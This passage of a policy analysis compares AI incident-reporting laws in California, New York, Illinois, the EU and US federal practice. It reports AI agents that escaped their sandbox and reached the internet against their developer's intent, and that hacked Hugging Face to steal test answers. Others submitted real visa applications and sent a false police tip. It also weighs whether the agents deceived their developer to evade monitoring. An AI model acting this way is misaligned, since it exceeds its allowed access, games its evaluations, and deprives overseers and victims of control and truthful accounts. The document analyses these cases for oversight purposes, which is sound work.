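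| Illinois, SB 315 | The same definition | 72 hours, or 24 in some cases | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027 for most provisions |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so it was in force throughout that year.

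New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the act borrows much of California's wording but sets a far shorter deadline. Illinois followed in July with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first to require independent safety audits. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says many of the law's substantive duties will not begin until 2028. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes the law's reporting deadlines.

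California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no fine under this law. New York also fines only large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in under an hour. DuPont's fine over PFOA was larger relative to its revenue, equal to three to four hours of sales.

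The effect of a reporting deadline depends on what triggers it as well as on its length. California's deadline starts running when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, so a developer could argue that it has not discovered one until its investigation is finished. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also starts the clock when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by prolonging an investigation. But neither law requires developers to search their records for incidents, so neither limits how long an incident can go undetected.

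California and New York don't require a developer to tell the victim either. If OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal had counted as a critical safety incident, California's deadline for reporting it would have been 27 August at the latest, because OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August. That was two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The report would have gone to an emergency office in California. SB 53 lets that office pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments or the owners of hacked computers.

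Both laws treat internal use more seriously than their weak incident rules suggest. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer specify a different schedule, while New York's office has to agree to one. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks, and they can be fined for not following it.

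SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban covers part of the fifth and sixth steps of the scale, a misleading version and outright denial. A company could still lie about a small break-in without violating the ban if the lie concerned neither catastrophic risk nor its framework.

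### Testing the Hugging Face attack against SB 53

Starting inside OpenAI would not have exempted the attack from SB 53. The law applies to a developer once it begins training a frontier model, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The research prototype would count as a frontier model if its training used enough computing power. Reporting would then depend on whether the attack fits one of the law's four categories of critical safety incident.

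| Category | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or removal, resulting in death or bodily injury | Little: the agents broke into a company that hosts models, but they wanted the answers to a test | Death or injury |
| 2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
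| 3. Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | The agents left their sandbox and reached the internet against OpenAI's intentions | Death or injury |
| 4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring this out | Possibly everything | Agreement on what several of the terms mean |

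The first three categories clearly don't apply because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is less straightforward. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed this category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank. The category has four elements, all of which must be present.

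**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents broke through a barrier and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers, but that does not necessarily mean they tried to deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that the public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did.

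**Subverting controls or monitoring.** This element is the easiest to satisfy, because the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get internet access that OpenAI had denied them.

**Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** The attack happened during a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI could argue that it had asked for this kind of behaviour. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met anyway, because the test was designed to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to make agents attack a real company. Their reading is better, because instructing an agent to break into a mock network does not include instructing it to trick its own developer.

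**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to prove, since the attack caused limited financial harm and fell far short of mass injury. One could answer that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. But the law sets no baseline for measuring the increase, and almost any improvement in hacking ability raises the risk somewhat.

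California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The officials' reading is defensible because two of the four elements are doubtful, but it also exposes a flaw in SB 53. Someone has to investigate an incident to learn whether a model was deceiving its developer, yet the state may hear of the incident only if the model was.

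The emergency rule has a similar gap. A developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the incident must fit one of the four categories, and three of those require serious harm to have already happened.

Even a mandatory report would have given California little information, because it needs to contain only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's first blog post, despite its omissions, already contained more than that.

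California will publish anonymised, combined information about the reports it has reviewed. The first edition is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If officials apply the same threshold to the other break-ins, that edition may leave out every incident that made the news in 2026.

### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Unlike the American reporting rules, the duty to keep track gives officials some basis for objecting when a developer fails to look for incidents.

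A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following, according to the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025):

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably does not cover it. They link to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) as support, but the summary at the top of that article says the attack was reportable and that future incidents may not be. The attack killed nobody, and Hugging Face recovered, but the third and fourth items leave more room for argument. Stolen login details might involve a breach of data protection law, and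 "serious harm to property" could include the cost of cleaning up a compromised network.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in guidance that courts do not have to follow. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also treats such breaches as reportable. The version published in July 2025 gives developers five days to make a first report after learning that their model was involved in a serious breach. For the Hugging Face attack, the deadline would have been 25 July.

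OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. This does not establish that the law required the report, because a cautious company may report an incident it had no duty to report.

Internal use is a bigger problem in Europe than in California. The AI Act exempts research activities, and lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say this exemption covers testing. If they are right, a developer could cause serious harm during a test without having to report it to the AI Office. The Commission could answer that a developer must assess the risks of a model it sells, and that a break-in during internal research shows it did so badly.

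### The AI Office's inquiry

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) described the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act.

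OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Euronews revealed the requests in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any EU organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that in its wider requests the Commission asked developers whether their models ran in environments the models could not escape.

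A European Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, published on 6 December), although several articles in October and November said that the EU had opened an investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

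The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. For a developer with sales of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also punish incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test a model itself, appoint independent experts and demand access to source code. With these powers, the inquiry could establish who knew what and when, unless the research exemption blocks it. METR's investigators had none of these powers at OpenAI and had to accept the terms the company offered.

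### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

One of the unintended actions Anthropic disclosed on 9 October involved the State Department. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

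The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly put right any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. The next day, Hoefer adds, the National Security Agency, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the technical standards agency NIST published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

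Their document defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event can qualify even if it causes no harm and affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent. A "control near miss" is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

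The Hugging Face attack would easily count as a control incident. The early July outage, when OpenAI's agents took over an internal service, would too, although no outsider could have noticed it. The visa applications would probably also count, since the model had been told to work in a practice environment.

But the practices are not binding. The task force said that developers "must" disclose, yet Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly required it. The demand has political force because the federal government is a customer of these companies and could ask Congress for stricter rules. A developer that ignored it would risk its relationship with the government but, on present evidence, would not break a disclosure law. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also signed a White House accord in September that commits them to controls and audits.

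States could give the federal practices legal force. California's emergency office can designate a federal law or guidance document as an alternative to SB 53's reporting rules if its standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this alternative and then failed to meet the federal standard would be violating California law. New York has a similar provision. A company might accept a broader definition if it could then write one report instead of three.

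### Near misses and the flood of reports

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The warnings OpenAI received before the Hugging Face attack show why. In late May, its agents were already reaching the internet without permission. A regulator that knew this then could have asked what OpenAI was doing to stop them, and might also have warned other developers, whose agents had been breaking into real systems since at least January.

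Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on what people can learn from an incident. A developer would report events that were unexpected, that showed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that revealed a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to trigger a report, but a report would no longer require either. However, whether an event counts as "unexpected" depends on what the developer says it expected. The federal definition is easier to check because it depends on whether the agent broke a limit set by the operator, and those limits are usually written down.

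Either definition could produce more reports than one person could read. AI companies were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in 2026. If they sent 20,000 reports a year and an official spent an hour on each, the work would occupy about ten people full time, and the few serious cases might get no more attention than the rest.

This is a good objection to reporting every near miss separately, but not to collecting the information. Arnold and Llerena suggest fast reports for the few severe incidents and periodic reports for most others, with companies free to combine and anonymise cases. They would also let regulators narrow the rules once a type of event is well understood. New York's new office has broad power to write such rules. California's annual review of SB 53's definitions covers which models and companies count, but not what counts as an incident, so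 lawmakers would probably have to widen that definition themselves.

METR and other evaluators argue that periodic reports also remove the pressure to rush an assessment before a product launch. A fixed date would make it harder for a developer to hold back bad news until after a share sale. But a quarterly report is far too slow to warn a victim. OpenAI could have met a quarterly deadline and still left Services Australia unaware for 29 days.

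If a detailed report would get in the way of fixing the problem, Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first and a full account later. The same approach would suit victims, who mainly need to know which system an agent entered and when. GovAI's seven recommendations set no deadline for telling victims, which is surprising after the Medicare case.

### Would reporting rules discourage testing?

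Polinsky and Shavell showed that requiring companies to disclose what they learn about product risks can discourage companies from investigating them. SB 53 creates a small version of this problem. It requires developers to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that does fewer assessments has less to report. The framework each developer must publish limits how far it can cut back on assessments, but the developer writes that framework itself.

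Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for the assessments, so that skipping one is itself a violation. Lawmakers would then have to know which tests to require, which is hard when the models change every few months. They could at least require developers to report on a fixed schedule, even if they have found nothing.

A strict reporting law would probably have only a modest effect on testing as a whole. Developers run hacking tests to learn what their models can do, and they would need that information to sell the models even without a regulator. The law is more likely to discourage searches of old records. Anthropic's search in July found three break-ins that no one had complained about, and a less scrupulous company might decide not to search its archive. Requiring developers to state in periodic reports how many transcripts they had searched, and how, could reduce that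 temptation.

GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only the passages that developers black out of their published documents, not transcripts of what their agents did. The voluntary federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs and preserved evidence.

Hoefer reports that Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, that Anthropic detected it in late September and that the police found out in early October. Most of the delay the police complained about therefore came before Anthropic detected the tip, which puts the case on the lowest step of the scale. Without a dated log of when staff first noticed the tip, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had detected it late or had known about it for two months and said nothing.

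Keeping every transcript would be expensive, and transcripts of company work may contain customers' data. A rule could require full transcripts for agents that can access the internet or that run with their safeguards switched off, and require less for other agents.

### Investigators and secrets

GovAI would require an independent investigation after a sufficiently serious incident or near miss. This would mainly change who sets the questions. Arnold and Llerena list what the public needed to know about the Hugging Face attack, including how OpenAI detected it, whether similar events had happened before, and how quickly the company alerted those affected. METR's agreed brief left out OpenAI's own conduct, which an investigator with legal powers could have insisted on including.

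GovAI also recommends better attribution of agents, which would help victims directly. Hugging Face spent days investigating an attacker it could not identify. If agents had carried a reliable sign of who was running them, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI at once. An agent that has escaped its controls might remove such a sign, so the sign would work best if built into the developer's network connections.

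Companies object that detailed reports could leak. The worry is reasonable, because a good report explains how an agent got into a system, and other systems may still have the same weakness. A government database of such reports would also attract hackers. SB 53 addresses the objection by exempting incident reports from public records law and restricting reports about internal use to officials who need them.

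Too much secrecy defeats the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict sharing what companies report about internal use, so information relevant to national security could end up "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They want states to share it with federal agencies, and the United States to exchange selected information with close allies. The AI Act already allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. GovAI also wants lessons to reach other developers. Anthropic began its July search only because of OpenAI's public disclosure, which shows the value of such sharing. Charnock and colleagues' proposal to publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators would suit most of these cases.

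### What a safe harbour could waive

A candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Company lawyers will therefore want reports to be short and vague. GovAI proposes pilot schemes that offer a safe harbour to developers that report early and candidly.

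The EPA's 1991 amnesty could attract companies because the daily fines for late reports added up quickly. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, and only for unreported incidents that meet the law's narrow definition, so waiving the fine would give a large developer very little incentive to report. A safe harbour would offer more in Europe, where the possible fine is hundreds of times larger, or in a state that first broadened its definition and raised its penalties.

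Lawsuits are the greater threat to most developers, and a regulator cannot waive them. The Commission's reporting template says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps a little. Lawmakers could go further and bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting them obtain the underlying logs and emails. Victims could still sue, and the company would have less to lose by reporting honestly.

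As with any leniency for self-reporting, the protection should end once outsiders start asking questions. Google's disclosure would not have qualified, because it came only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.
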